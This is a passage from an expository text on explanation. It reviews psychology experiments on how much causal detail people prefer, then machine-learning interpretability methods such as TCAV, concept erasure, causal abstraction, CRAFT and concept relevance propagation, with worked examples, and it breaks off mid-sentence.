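Kinney and Lombrozo tested their theory in six studies with 2,364 participants in the United States. In the first, participants read about experiments on an invented insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, 70% of Bricofly larvae developed blue wings in a warm, dry tank, and only 1% did in a cold tank. In a warm, humid tank, the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant's group. Participants then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, such as that a warm tank causes blue wings, or that a warm, humid tank does.

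When humidity made no difference, participants rated the shorter claim higher on average. At 85%, where leaving out humidity loses 0.01 bits, ratings of the two claims did not differ significantly. At 98%, where the loss is 0.06 bits, participants preferred the detailed claim. The proportion who rated the shorter claim strictly higher fell from 36% to 21% to 10% across the three conditions. The preference for compression is therefore real but modest, since only about a third of participants rated the shorter claim higher even when the extra detail was useless.

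In the second study, participants rated the shorter claim before they saw the detailed ones, in case the direct comparison had affected the earlier answers. The pattern was similar. 39% rated the shorter claim strictly higher when there was no loss, and only 2% did when the loss was 0.11 bits.

The third study tested a rival theory that people choose the cause that most increases the probability of the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo constructed three sets of results for which the theories made different predictions, and the ratings matched the predictions based on information loss.

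In the fourth study, participants had to stock a pharmacy with every headache medicine that helped at least a certain percentage of patients. An invented ingredient, Reptol, came in two types. Type 1 helped 85% or 98% of patients, and Type 2 helped 70%. If the threshold was 50%, both types qualified, and participants rated the claim that Reptol relieves headaches about as highly as the claim that Type-1 Reptol does. If the threshold was 80%, only Type 1 qualified, and they preferred the claim that named it. The medical data were the same in both cases, so the stocking decision alone changed the preferred level of detail. Kinney and Lombrozo excluded 408 people who failed comprehension checks and kept 372, but including everyone gave similar results.

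In the fifth study, participants described in their own words what they had learned. Those who didn't need to distinguish the types more often wrote that Reptol worked regardless of type, while the others were more likely to mention the difference. The amount of information lost had no significant effect this time.

The sixth study used a role-playing game to test whether people compress information for their own use as well as for others. Participants saw the strengths of three mushrooms and two flowers as remedies, then bought a note card to consult later. One card had only the information that mushrooms are stronger than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. When both cards cost 100 coins, a large majority chose the ranking. When the ranking cost 120, many chose the short card, especially if the mushrooms were almost equally strong (82, 81 and 80) rather than very different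 (99, 81 and 63). In another version of this study, Kinney and Lombrozo again found that price affected people's choices, but they did not find an effect of the value of the lost information.

All the scenarios were simple enough to understand in a few minutes, so the studies don't establish how scientists or other experts choose a level of detail for problems they have worked on for years.

Memory experiments provide further evidence that people compress what they learn, not only what they say. In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had participants learn which objects switched on a machine. For some, only an object's shape mattered, and for others only its colour. After 16 trials, participants had to pick the picture of the last trial from four options. Only about 45% were correct. About 30% chose an object that matched on the feature that mattered but not on the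 other. People who had seen just two trials, too few for most of them to learn the rule, remembered the object better.

In a second experiment, participants predicted whether a cube sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. When Shin and colleagues later asked them where each cube had stopped, most of their wrong answers were still on the correct side of the line. They had remembered which side the cube stopped on, as their task required, but not its exact position.

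### When people prefer the details

However, Kinney and Lombrozo cite other experiments, from 2017, in which people preferred concrete explanations to abstract ones. Participants read a news report about a landslide or a poor strawberry harvest, then rated explanations with exact figures, such as a slope of 37 degrees, higher than those that just called the slope steep. But when the researchers asked how far each factor had caused the event, the exact and general descriptions got similar ratings, so participants' preference for exact figures didn't come from seeing them as stronger causes.

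A follow-up, Experiment 2b, used twelve everyday events. In one, a man crashes his car after drinking heavily. The concrete explanation lists eight shots of vodka and three gin and tonics, while the abstract one refers to an excessive amount of alcohol. On a scale from poor to excellent, participants rated the concrete explanations 77.07 on average and the abstract ones 67.26. In two of the three sets of experiments, participants didn't rate explanations lower for including irrelevant facts.

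The preference reversed in Experiment 3b, where the concrete term didn't reveal why the cause mattered. To explain a warehouse fire, participants preferred "a highly flammable material" to "ethyl chloride". Across twelve such events, the abstract explanations averaged 82.50 and the concrete ones 68.18.

Kinney and Lombrozo reconcile these results with their own by distinguishing general patterns from single events. "Raising larvae in a warm, humid tank causes blue wings" is a rule for future cases, which is misleading if humidity makes no difference. A list of Michael's drinks explains a single event, and nobody will infer from it that car crashes require gin.

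The ethyl chloride result suggests another reason. Anyone who reads about eight shots of vodka can work out that Michael had drunk too much, so the concrete explanation includes the abstract one and adds to it. But most people can't tell from the name "ethyl chloride" that it burns easily. In Kinney and Lombrozo's terms, the abstract version loses information about Michael's evening that may be valuable to someone who doesn't yet know what they will need it for. For example, an insurer may want to know exactly what he drank, even though an official planning a road safety campaign may not.

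These explanations are plausible, but neither team tested them directly by presenting the same material both as a single event and as a general pattern.

People may also drop details when they repeat an explanation, even if they liked hearing them. Aronowitz, Lewry and Lombrozo, in *Experiential Explanations in Iterated Learning*, compared scientific explanations that tell a concrete story with ones that appeal to general principles. In two studies, with 195 and 843 participants, people passed the explanations along a chain. Both kinds survived about equally well, but the stories became significantly more abstract with retelling, while the abstract explanations stayed as abstract as they began. This is consistent with Shin and colleagues' finding that people forget what they don't need.

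### What the listener contributes

The right level also depends on who is asking. In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed social science research on everyday explanation and pointed out to AI researchers that it is contrastive, selective and social. An explanation is *contrastive* if it gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. If someone asks why the pigeon pecked at this target rather than the cyan one, "because it's red" is a good answer, but if they ask why this pigeon pecked and the one next to it didn't, the answer is the first pigeon's training.

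The contrast helps with *selection*, which means choosing a few causes from many. Explainers can leave out anything that is the same in both cases, such as the light in the room or the pigeon's working eyes. Explanation is also social, because explainers adjust what they say to what they think the listener already knows.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied shared background in explanations from a machine. Their program explains the conclusions of a reasoning system that can infer, for example, that a ship is fishing illegally. It produces several versions of each explanation by removing one type of information at a time. The researchers showed these versions to 123 members of the public and five industry experts. People generally preferred fuller versions that left out the lowest-level steps of logic. They gave lower ratings to explanations with common sense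 or background they didn't need, and the experts needed less background than the public. Every item was relevant to the system's reasoning, so relevance to the machine's conclusion isn't enough to decide what to tell a person.

Listeners also add things that the explainer never said. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people interpret a machine's behaviour with the same *folk concepts*, or everyday ideas, that they use to explain why a person did something. The main one is *intentionality*, which in philosophy means the mind's ability to represent things in the world, rather than purpose. People readily attribute minds even to simple moving shapes, and computer science students do the same with AI systems.

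Jacovi and colleagues divide an explanation of behaviour into four parts, which they illustrate with a self-driving car that hits a wall:

- The *internal representation* is how the car's software represents the situation. It has classified a 20 km/h speed sign as a 50 km/h sign.
- The *representation causes* are the things that led to this, namely the sign and some debris on the camera.
- An *external cause* affects the outcome without affecting the representation. Here it is a hidden bump that throws the car off the road.
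- The *contrast case* is what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the software would have read the sign correctly.

If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people tend to fill it in themselves and may get it wrong. Input attribution usually provides a representation cause but no internal representation, so highlighting a red sports car doesn't show whether its colour or its type mattered.

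Explanations that name a concept may not show which part of the input the model reacted to. If a user learns that a model detected whiskers in a picture of a cat, they will probably assume it reacted to the cat's whiskers, although it may have reacted to blades of grass. Jacovi and colleagues identified these failures by analysing the methods and inventing examples. They didn't measure how often real users make such mistakes.

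Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the user's understanding is *coherent*, meaning that the user finds no contradiction when they observe more of the model's behaviour. They want explanations to be interactive because users can revise their understanding as they go. On this view, faithfulness helps but isn't strictly necessary. The standard is practical, but it depends heavily on which cases the user checks. In the four-pixel example, someone who believes that the brightness model detects vertical bars will find no contradiction until they try a horizontal one.

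### Requirements for an explainer

Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know why a colleague with the same salary got one, and what to change before applying again. "Your income varies too much from month to month" may be enough detail for the applicant. An auditor looking for discrimination might need to know whether the model treats seasonal workers differently from freelancers. An explainer, human or machine, therefore has to find out what the listener is comparing the decision with and what they will do with the answer. It also has to keep the finer detail available, because the applicant's explanation leaves out what the auditor needs.

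The wording has to make clear why the cause matters. "High revolving utilisation" is obscure to many applicants, so "you have used most of your credit limit" is better. The explainer can leave out what the listener already knows, and should use few enough concepts for the listener to handle. But people fill gaps with their own assumptions, so it is safer to say what in the application led the model to the concept, and what the decision would have been without that concept.

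If the explainer is a machine, someone also has to check that the model uses the concepts named in the explanation, because people will assume it does.

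## Measuring how much a named concept matters to a model

To check whether a model uses a concept such as "striped", researchers have to find something in the network that corresponds to it. They commonly collect pictures that show the concept and compare the network's activations for them with those for other pictures. They can then measure how the output responds to that difference, erase the difference, or swap it between inputs.

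### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It works on a network that has already been trained, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes. To test how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", a researcher does the following:

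1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. Thirty pictures of a concept can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the concept vector v is the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activation, and take the dot product of this gradient with v.
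5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the dot product is positive. This is the TCAV score.

The dot product is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves slightly in the "striped" direction. If h turns an input x into an activation, gₖ turns the activation into the score for class k, and Xₖ is the set of inputs in that class, then

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of x in Xₖ with S(x) > 0) / (number of x in Xₖ)

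Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). For three photographs of zebras, the gradients are (1, 0), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The dot products are 0.6, −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The score depends only on the signs, so it would still be 2/3 if the 0.7 were 0.001.

A score of 2/3 on three photographs is no evidence that stripes matter. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of every dot product, so one of any two opposite directions scores at least 2/3 here, and a random direction would do as well as "striped" half the time. Kim and colleagues guard against such results by refitting the vector, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. Yeh and colleagues describe a version that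 instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors fitted to random pictures in place of the concept's examples. In one image classifier, the test rejected a misleadingly high score for "dotted" on zebras at one layer.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they could check independently what the networks relied on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption such as "cab" on each, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to see how well each network classified the pictures alone. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and all had high TCAV scores for it. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these differences.

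They then showed 50 people heatmaps of two of these networks, made with integrated gradients and one other method, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to each network. People correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Nobody in the experiment saw TCAV scores, so it is better evidence against heatmaps than for concept scores.

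One medical test of TCAV used a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 (moderate) had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1 (mild). This fitted a known error in which the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor consulted for the test said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

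### Reading a concept, sensitivity to it, and use of it

Three claims about a concept and a model are easy to confuse: that a classifier can read the concept from the activations, that the output is sensitive to the concept's direction, and that the model uses the concept. Kůr and colleagues separate reading a concept, which they call concept detection, from measuring its effect on a class. TCAV's classifier establishes the first claim and its dot products test the second, but neither establishes that the model uses the concept.

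A toy network shows how a concept can be readable from a model's activations but have no effect on its output. Suppose the first number in the network's activation rises with a horse-like shape and the second with stripes, and the zebra score equals the first number alone. If a researcher fits the concept vector to striped shirts, awnings and wallpaper, it will be close to (0, 1) and detect stripes very well. But the gradient of the zebra score is always (1, 0), so its dot product with the concept vector is close to 0.

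Now suppose that half of the striped pictures show zebras. Horse shapes are then more common in the striped set than in the random set, and fitting the classifier may give the vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.6 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1. The output is sensitive to this vector, but the vector mixes stripes with horse shapes. Refitting with new random pictures won't reveal the mistake, because the zebras are still among the striped examples.

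Real concept vectors contain such associations. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the three most similar showed pinstripes.

TCAV can also miss a concept the network depends on, because its gradients, like pixel gradients, are close to zero where the score has levelled off.

Philosophers have asked what it takes for part of a system to represent a property, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if a network's stripe detector responds to the shadow of a fence and the network then outputs "zebra", the false detection explains the error.

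### Dependence on the example set

The toy network also shows that a concept vector's meaning depends partly on the choice of examples. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by explaining the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two public collections of labelled images.

The explanations differed greatly depending on which collection of pictures was used. One simple method predicts the classifier's output from the concepts in each picture. Its top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method labels individual neurons, and it gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels when the collection changed. One neuron's label went from "pool table" to "horse".

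For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts on each of two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They then measured the cosine similarity between each concept's two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was below 0.1, although the vectors were reasonably good at detecting their concepts in the collection they came from. A layer with hundreds of numbers can contain many directions that separate the same pictures, and moving along each may affect the output differently. The researchers suspect that the vectors differed because the collections do. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

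They also questioned an assumption behind many concept explanations. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network detects these objects first and infers the room from them. This is less plausible if the objects are harder to learn than the room. To compare how hard they are to learn, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier ranks pictures that contain a concept above pictures that don't, adjusting for how common each concept is.

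| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Bathroom (class) | 43.3% |
| Toilet | 39.9% |
| Shower | 18.8% |
| Countertop | 12.6% |
| Bathtub | 11.1% |
| Screen door | 9.6% |

All five top concepts in the explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than the class itself. Across the whole vocabulary, the median learnability score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. On a set of bird pictures, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

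These scores come from a separate network's activations, so they don't prove that the scene classifier fails to detect toilets. But activations from a network trained on scenes gave similar results, and it is hard to see how a network could judge scenes reliably from much less reliable judgements about concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example sets that resemble the model's training data, choosing concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and limiting an explanation to at most 32 concepts. They acknowledge that few image collections have the labels this requires.

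### Erasing a concept

A more direct test of use is to remove the concept from the activation and see whether the output changes. The simplest way is to subtract the part of the activation z that lies along the concept vector. For a vector v of length 1, the result is

r = z − (z · v)v

If z is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then z · v = 2 and the erased activation is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is 0, as intended.

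In the toy network that ignores stripes, this erasure reduces the zebra score from 2 to 0.8, so stripes seem to matter. With the purer vector (0, 1), the erased activation is (2, 0) and the score stays at 2. Erasure therefore tests whether the model uses whatever the vector represents, and a bad set of examples can give misleading results, as it can with TCAV.

Removing one concept can also disturb others whose vectors point in similar directions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* compares three ways of limiting the damage:

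- *Orthogonal erasure* extends the subtraction above to several concepts. It sets the strength of the erased concepts to zero and leaves the activation's dot products with the other concept vectors unchanged.
- *SPLiCE* rewrites the activation as a sum of a few concept vectors and drops the unwanted ones. The rewriting is approximate, and with one type of network it often changed the prediction before anything had been erased.
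- *LEACE* uses labelled examples to find the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

LEACE has the strongest guarantee, but it covers only linear classifiers, and later layers of the network may still recover the concept non-linearly. LEACE also does not solve the problem of mixed examples. If most of the striped pictures show zebras, removing everything that correlates linearly with the label "striped" also removes some information about horse shape.

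### Sufficient and necessary sets of concepts

Erasing concepts one at a time can miss the importance of concepts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network outputs "ship" if it detects either a harbour or a mast, and a photograph contains both. Erasing only one leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to matter, but erasing both changes it.

The 2026 study deals with this by searching for sets of concepts. A set is *sufficient* if the prediction stays the same when the researcher erases all the other concepts. It is *necessary*, in the study's sense, if erasing only the concepts in the set changes the prediction. The study looks for minimal sets, which would no longer be sufficient or necessary if any concept were removed from them. In the example, "harbour" and "mast" are each sufficient alone, and the only minimal necessary set contains both.

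The researchers defined each concept with several written captions, so they didn't need example pictures. They converted the captions into vectors with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared space. They then fitted linear maps to translate activations from the network under study into CLIP's space and back. The vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts.

With that many concepts, nobody can check every combination. The researchers therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Under this assumption, checking whether a given set is sufficient or necessary takes only one run of the network's later layers. They report evidence that the assumption usually holds, but it can fail. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose output depends on whether the number of features present is odd, so someone who knows every feature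 except one can only guess the output. Erasing two of the features present leaves that model's output the same, but then restoring just one of them changes it.

For some photographs that a network correctly classified as ships, "harbour" was a sufficient set, and "forest" was a sufficient set for deer. For some ships, a necessary set combined "bay" with a negative signal for "countryside", meaning the activation pointed away from that concept.

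The search sometimes found thousands of different sets, but for most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets, which suits people's preference for a few general causes.

However, some of the widely applicable sets were odd. One set for ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Either the network relies on something strange in these pictures, or the vector labelled "sausage" represents something else. The erasure method also affects the result. For photographs that one network correctly classified as cars, the most productive search found about 548 sufficient sets per image with orthogonal erasure and about 92 with SPLiCE. With LEACE, no search found any within its limits. Whether a set is sufficient or necessary therefore depends on the vocabulary and the erasure method.

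### Causal abstraction

An explanation usually describes both which concepts matter and how they combine, as in "the network checks whether each pair matches, then compares the answers". Causal abstraction gives one precise definition of what it means for such a high-level account to be true of a network.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the idea with an election. A detailed model contains 99 voters and two advertisements that may influence them. A simpler model replaces the voters with three groups and records only each group's total and who won. Suppose the campaign runs the first advertisement. We could work out how all 99 people vote and then add up the votes in each group, or work out directly how the groups respond. The simpler model is faithful if both methods give the same result. The comparison has to specify which changes count, because changing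 a single person's vote has no obvious counterpart in a model of groups.

For a network L and a high-level account H, the condition is

τ(result of L after change i) = result of H after change ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the account, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the account. The condition must hold for every change in the agreed set. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network and its account that "unfold in the same way, under any intervention".

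Researchers usually test the condition by swapping activations between inputs, as Anthropic did when it replaced Texas with California. In a simple example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is four numbers in two pairs, and the network must output "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. According to the high-level account, the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The units for the first pair compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal. Two more units do the same for the second pair.

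The inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) each contain one matching pair and one that doesn't match, so the network outputs "no" for both. If we run the first input but replace the units for its second pair with their values from the second input, all four units are zero. Both pairs now count as matching, so the account predicts "yes", and the network does output "yes". Neither input produces this output by itself, so the swap is strong evidence that these units work as the account describes. Swapping also has an advantage over erasure, because each replacement value is one that the network computes for some input.

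Trained networks rarely contain groups of neurons that match the account this neatly. In a network that had learned the same task, researchers found no such groups, but they did find a match after rotating the layer's activations. Each new coordinate is then a weighted sum of neurons, much like the strength of a concept along its vector. An automatic search chooses the rotation that makes the most swaps come out as the account predicts. The usual measure of success is the share of new swaps that match the account's predictions, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

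### When almost any account fits

A rotation is a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem has a few other conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
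- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.

These conditions are mild. The basic problem is that if a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation that the account attributes to the network.

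Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that this can happen even with networks that can't do the task. On the task with two pairs, a flexible map achieved over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The account they tested was that the model works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. With flexible maps, this account fitted untrained models perfectly. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the largest model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose along with the model's ability to do the task.

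Not every attempt succeeded. For the task with two pairs, an account in which the network copies its first item stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

Researchers could allow only linear maps, but they might then miss concepts that a network stores non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, although this may be partly because most researchers have looked only for linear representations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an additional assumption about how networks store information, and that researchers don't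 yet have a principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still think causal abstraction is a reasonable minimum standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm, because even a contrived map lets a researcher control the network in the way the account describes. However, they argue that such an account can be true without being a good explanation. People want explanations that help them predict what a system will do in new cases, and a map that fits the cases already tested may be useless for this.

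In their example, a child learns to compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child really works out whether each pair matches, the skill should extend to pairs of arrows. An account of a network should pass a similar test. If a researcher has located the concepts a language model seems to use to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, those concepts should still predict the model's answers when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which concepts located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variations.

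This reply is convincing, but it means that high accuracy on swaps is no longer enough. A researcher also needs to test the map on unfamiliar kinds of input and repeat the search on an untrained network, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with heatmaps. If the account fits the untrained network equally well, the fit reflects the map's power and shows very little about what the trained network learned.

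## Finding a model's concepts without labels

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for, which is a serious limit when a model makes an odd mistake. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The paper's method traced the mistake mainly to two concepts, dirt and ski pants, and hardly anyone would have thought to test the second. The classifier linked ski pants with shovels because people in the training pictures of shovels are often clearing snow.

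*Concept discovery* starts from the activations instead. A program looks for patterns that recur across many inputs and measures how much each one matters to the output. A person or another model then names the patterns.

### Encoders and decoders

Most discovery methods fit a scheme that Kůr and colleagues call a *concept autoencoder*. An *encoder* E turns an activation z into a list of concept values v, and a *decoder* D uses v to rebuild the activation approximately. The rest of the network, g, can then run on the rebuilt activation:

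x → z = h(x) → v = E(z) → ẑ = D(v) → g(ẑ)

The methods that score pixels can also score the concept values in v. For example, a researcher can set one concept's value to zero, rebuild the activation and measure how far the output falls. The resulting scores explain g(ẑ), the output from the rebuilt activation, which may differ from the model's real output, f(x).

ACE (2019), an early method of this kind, cut pictures of one class into segments, ran each segment through the network and sorted the activations into clusters. The centre of each cluster served as a concept vector, and TCAV scored its importance. ACE needed no labels, but it padded each segment with a plain colour, which could distort the activations, and it discarded segments that didn't fit a cluster.

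Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE and its successors solve the same problem under different constraints. Let each row of a matrix A be the activation for one picture or part of a picture. The task is to find two smaller matrices whose product approximates A:

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one picture contains. Clustering allows only one concept per row. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any mixture, including negative amounts, but requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in U and W to be zero or more.

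The researchers compared the three on ten classes of pictures. These are their results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of concept values that are zero | Change in concepts between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA rebuilds the activations best, but its concepts change most when it runs on a different subset of pictures. It also finds directions in which pictures vary, so it can miss a concept that every picture of a class shares, such as a dog's head. NMF is a reasonable compromise, though the errors are large for all three methods.

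### Factorising the activations of an image classifier

CRAFT uses NMF. To find the concepts behind a class such as "chain saw", it does the following:

1. Collect the pictures that the network classifies as chain saws. This includes its mistakes, since the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels.
2. Cut random crops from them and resize each crop to fill the network's input.
3. Record the activations for all the crops at one layer. These form the matrix A.
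4. Find the non-negative U and W that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², which is half the sum of the squared errors.
5. For each concept, look at the crops with the highest values in U and give it a name.

Because no number is negative, concepts can only add to one another, so each crop becomes a sum of parts. For "chain saw", the parts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A new picture needs only a small calculation that keeps W fixed and finds the best-fitting concept values.

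Suppose a layer's activation has three numbers and the method has found two concepts, "blade" with the vector (2, 0, 1) and "leaves" with (0, 1, 1). A new picture has the activation (3.9, 0.8, 3.2). The best fit is 2 units of blade and 1 of leaves, which rebuilds the activation as (4, 1, 3).

The next step is to measure how much each concept matters. This is easy at a network's last layer, where the class score is often a weighted sum of the activations. The ICE method, introduced in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), works at this layer. If the chain saw score uses the weights (1, −1, 0.5), one unit of blade adds 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 to it and one unit of leaves adds −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The picture contains two units of blade and one of leaves, so these concepts contribute 5 and −0.5, for a total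 of 4.5. The real activation gives 3.9 − 0.8 + 1.6 = 4.7, so the concepts leave 0.2 of the score unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap for all 1,000 classes of a standard image collection and 200 species of birds. With 30 or more concepts per class, running the classifier on rebuilt activations lowered its accuracy by 2–5%. They suggest that people could use this slightly less accurate classifier where correct explanations matter most, because the concepts fully account for its outputs.

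At earlier layers, g isn't linear, and a concept's effect depends on which others are present. CRAFT handles this by multiplying each concept value by its own random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and recording the output Y. A concept's *total Sobol index* is the share of the variation in Y that involves its multiplier mᵢ:

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except mᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

In the chain saw example, Y = 5m₁ − 0.5m₂ plus a constant. The Sobol index is 25/25.25 = 0.99 for blade and 0.01 for leaves. It has no sign, so it doesn't show that leaves count against the class. In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index changed the output faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

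The choice of layer also affects which concepts appear, because later layers tend to merge the different things that belong to one class. If a person can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

Fel and colleagues tested whether this helps by asking people to pick out, from five crops, the one that came from a different concept. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other volunteers 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. After CRAFT had split the concepts further, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, although only the increase among the other volunteers was statistically significant. People could evidently see that the crops belonged together, but the test doesn't show that they would name the property the network responds to.

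### Which concept mattered, and where

CRAFT can draw a separate heatmap for each concept. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) does this without learning a dictionary of concepts. It treats each *channel* of an image network as a possible concept. A channel is a group of units that together apply one filter at every position.

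Concept relevance propagation extends an older method that starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, then unit i in the layer below receives

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the amount that i contributed to j's input and zⱼ is the total input to j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. To isolate one concept, the method sets the relevance of every other channel in the chosen layer to zero before it continues downwards.

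Suppose a network gives a picture a "dog" score of 10, of which 6 passes through a channel for fur and 3 through one for eyes. If the dog's back supplies three quarters of the fur channel's input and its ears supply the rest, the heatmap for fur assigns a relevance of 4.5 to the back and 1.5 to the ears. An ordinary heatmap would add these values to the relevance from the other channels.

An ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, mostly highlighted the head. Concept relevance propagation showed that the most relevant concept was the dotted texture of the plumage. A "red spot" channel was relevant at the head and also at the tail, where the bird has a strip of red.

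Researchers guess these names from example pictures, so the names depend on which examples they choose. They usually collect the pictures that activate a channel most, but Achtibat and colleagues collect those in which the channel is most relevant to the output. For one group of channels, the most activating pictures suggested "white strokes", while the most relevant ones showed that the network mainly used these channels to detect written characters. The network was using a watermark to help it recognise safes.

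A search for other classes that relied on one of these channels found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. But the network also used the channel legitimately, for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it would damage other predictions. Setting the 20 most relevant channels to zero reduced the network's confidence in "safe" but didn't prevent it from recognising the picture.

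Activation can also mislead by making channels with different roles look redundant. In one network, four channels responded to buttons. Two represented round buttons, and they supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop". One represented keyboard keys and did the opposite. The fourth mattered mostly for typewriters.

The researchers also ran a user study in which 25 people per method judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. With concept relevance propagation, they answered correctly in 89% of cases where it had and 73% where it hadn't. The best ordinary heatmaps, from Grad-CAM, gave 75% and 53%, and integrated gradients gave 54% and 50%, close to guessing. But participants found the concept explanations the least clear, and the participants who used integrated gradients were the most confident.

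### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

A concept autoencoder loses information, so the concepts may not be enough to account for the model's output. In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues proved a limit on how much can go wrong. They use root mean square averages over a set of inputs to define three errors:

- The *reconstruction error* is the average distance between the activation z and the rebuilt activation D(E(z)).
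- The *fidelity error* is the average difference between the model's output and the output it gives when it runs on the rebuilt activation.
- The *completeness error* is the smallest average difference from the model's output that any function of the concept values could achieve. It measures whether the values contain enough information, regardless of how well the decoder uses it.

The bound also depends on the *Lipschitz constant* L of g, the part of the network after the chosen layer. If two activations are a distance d apart, their outputs can differ by at most L × d. The result is

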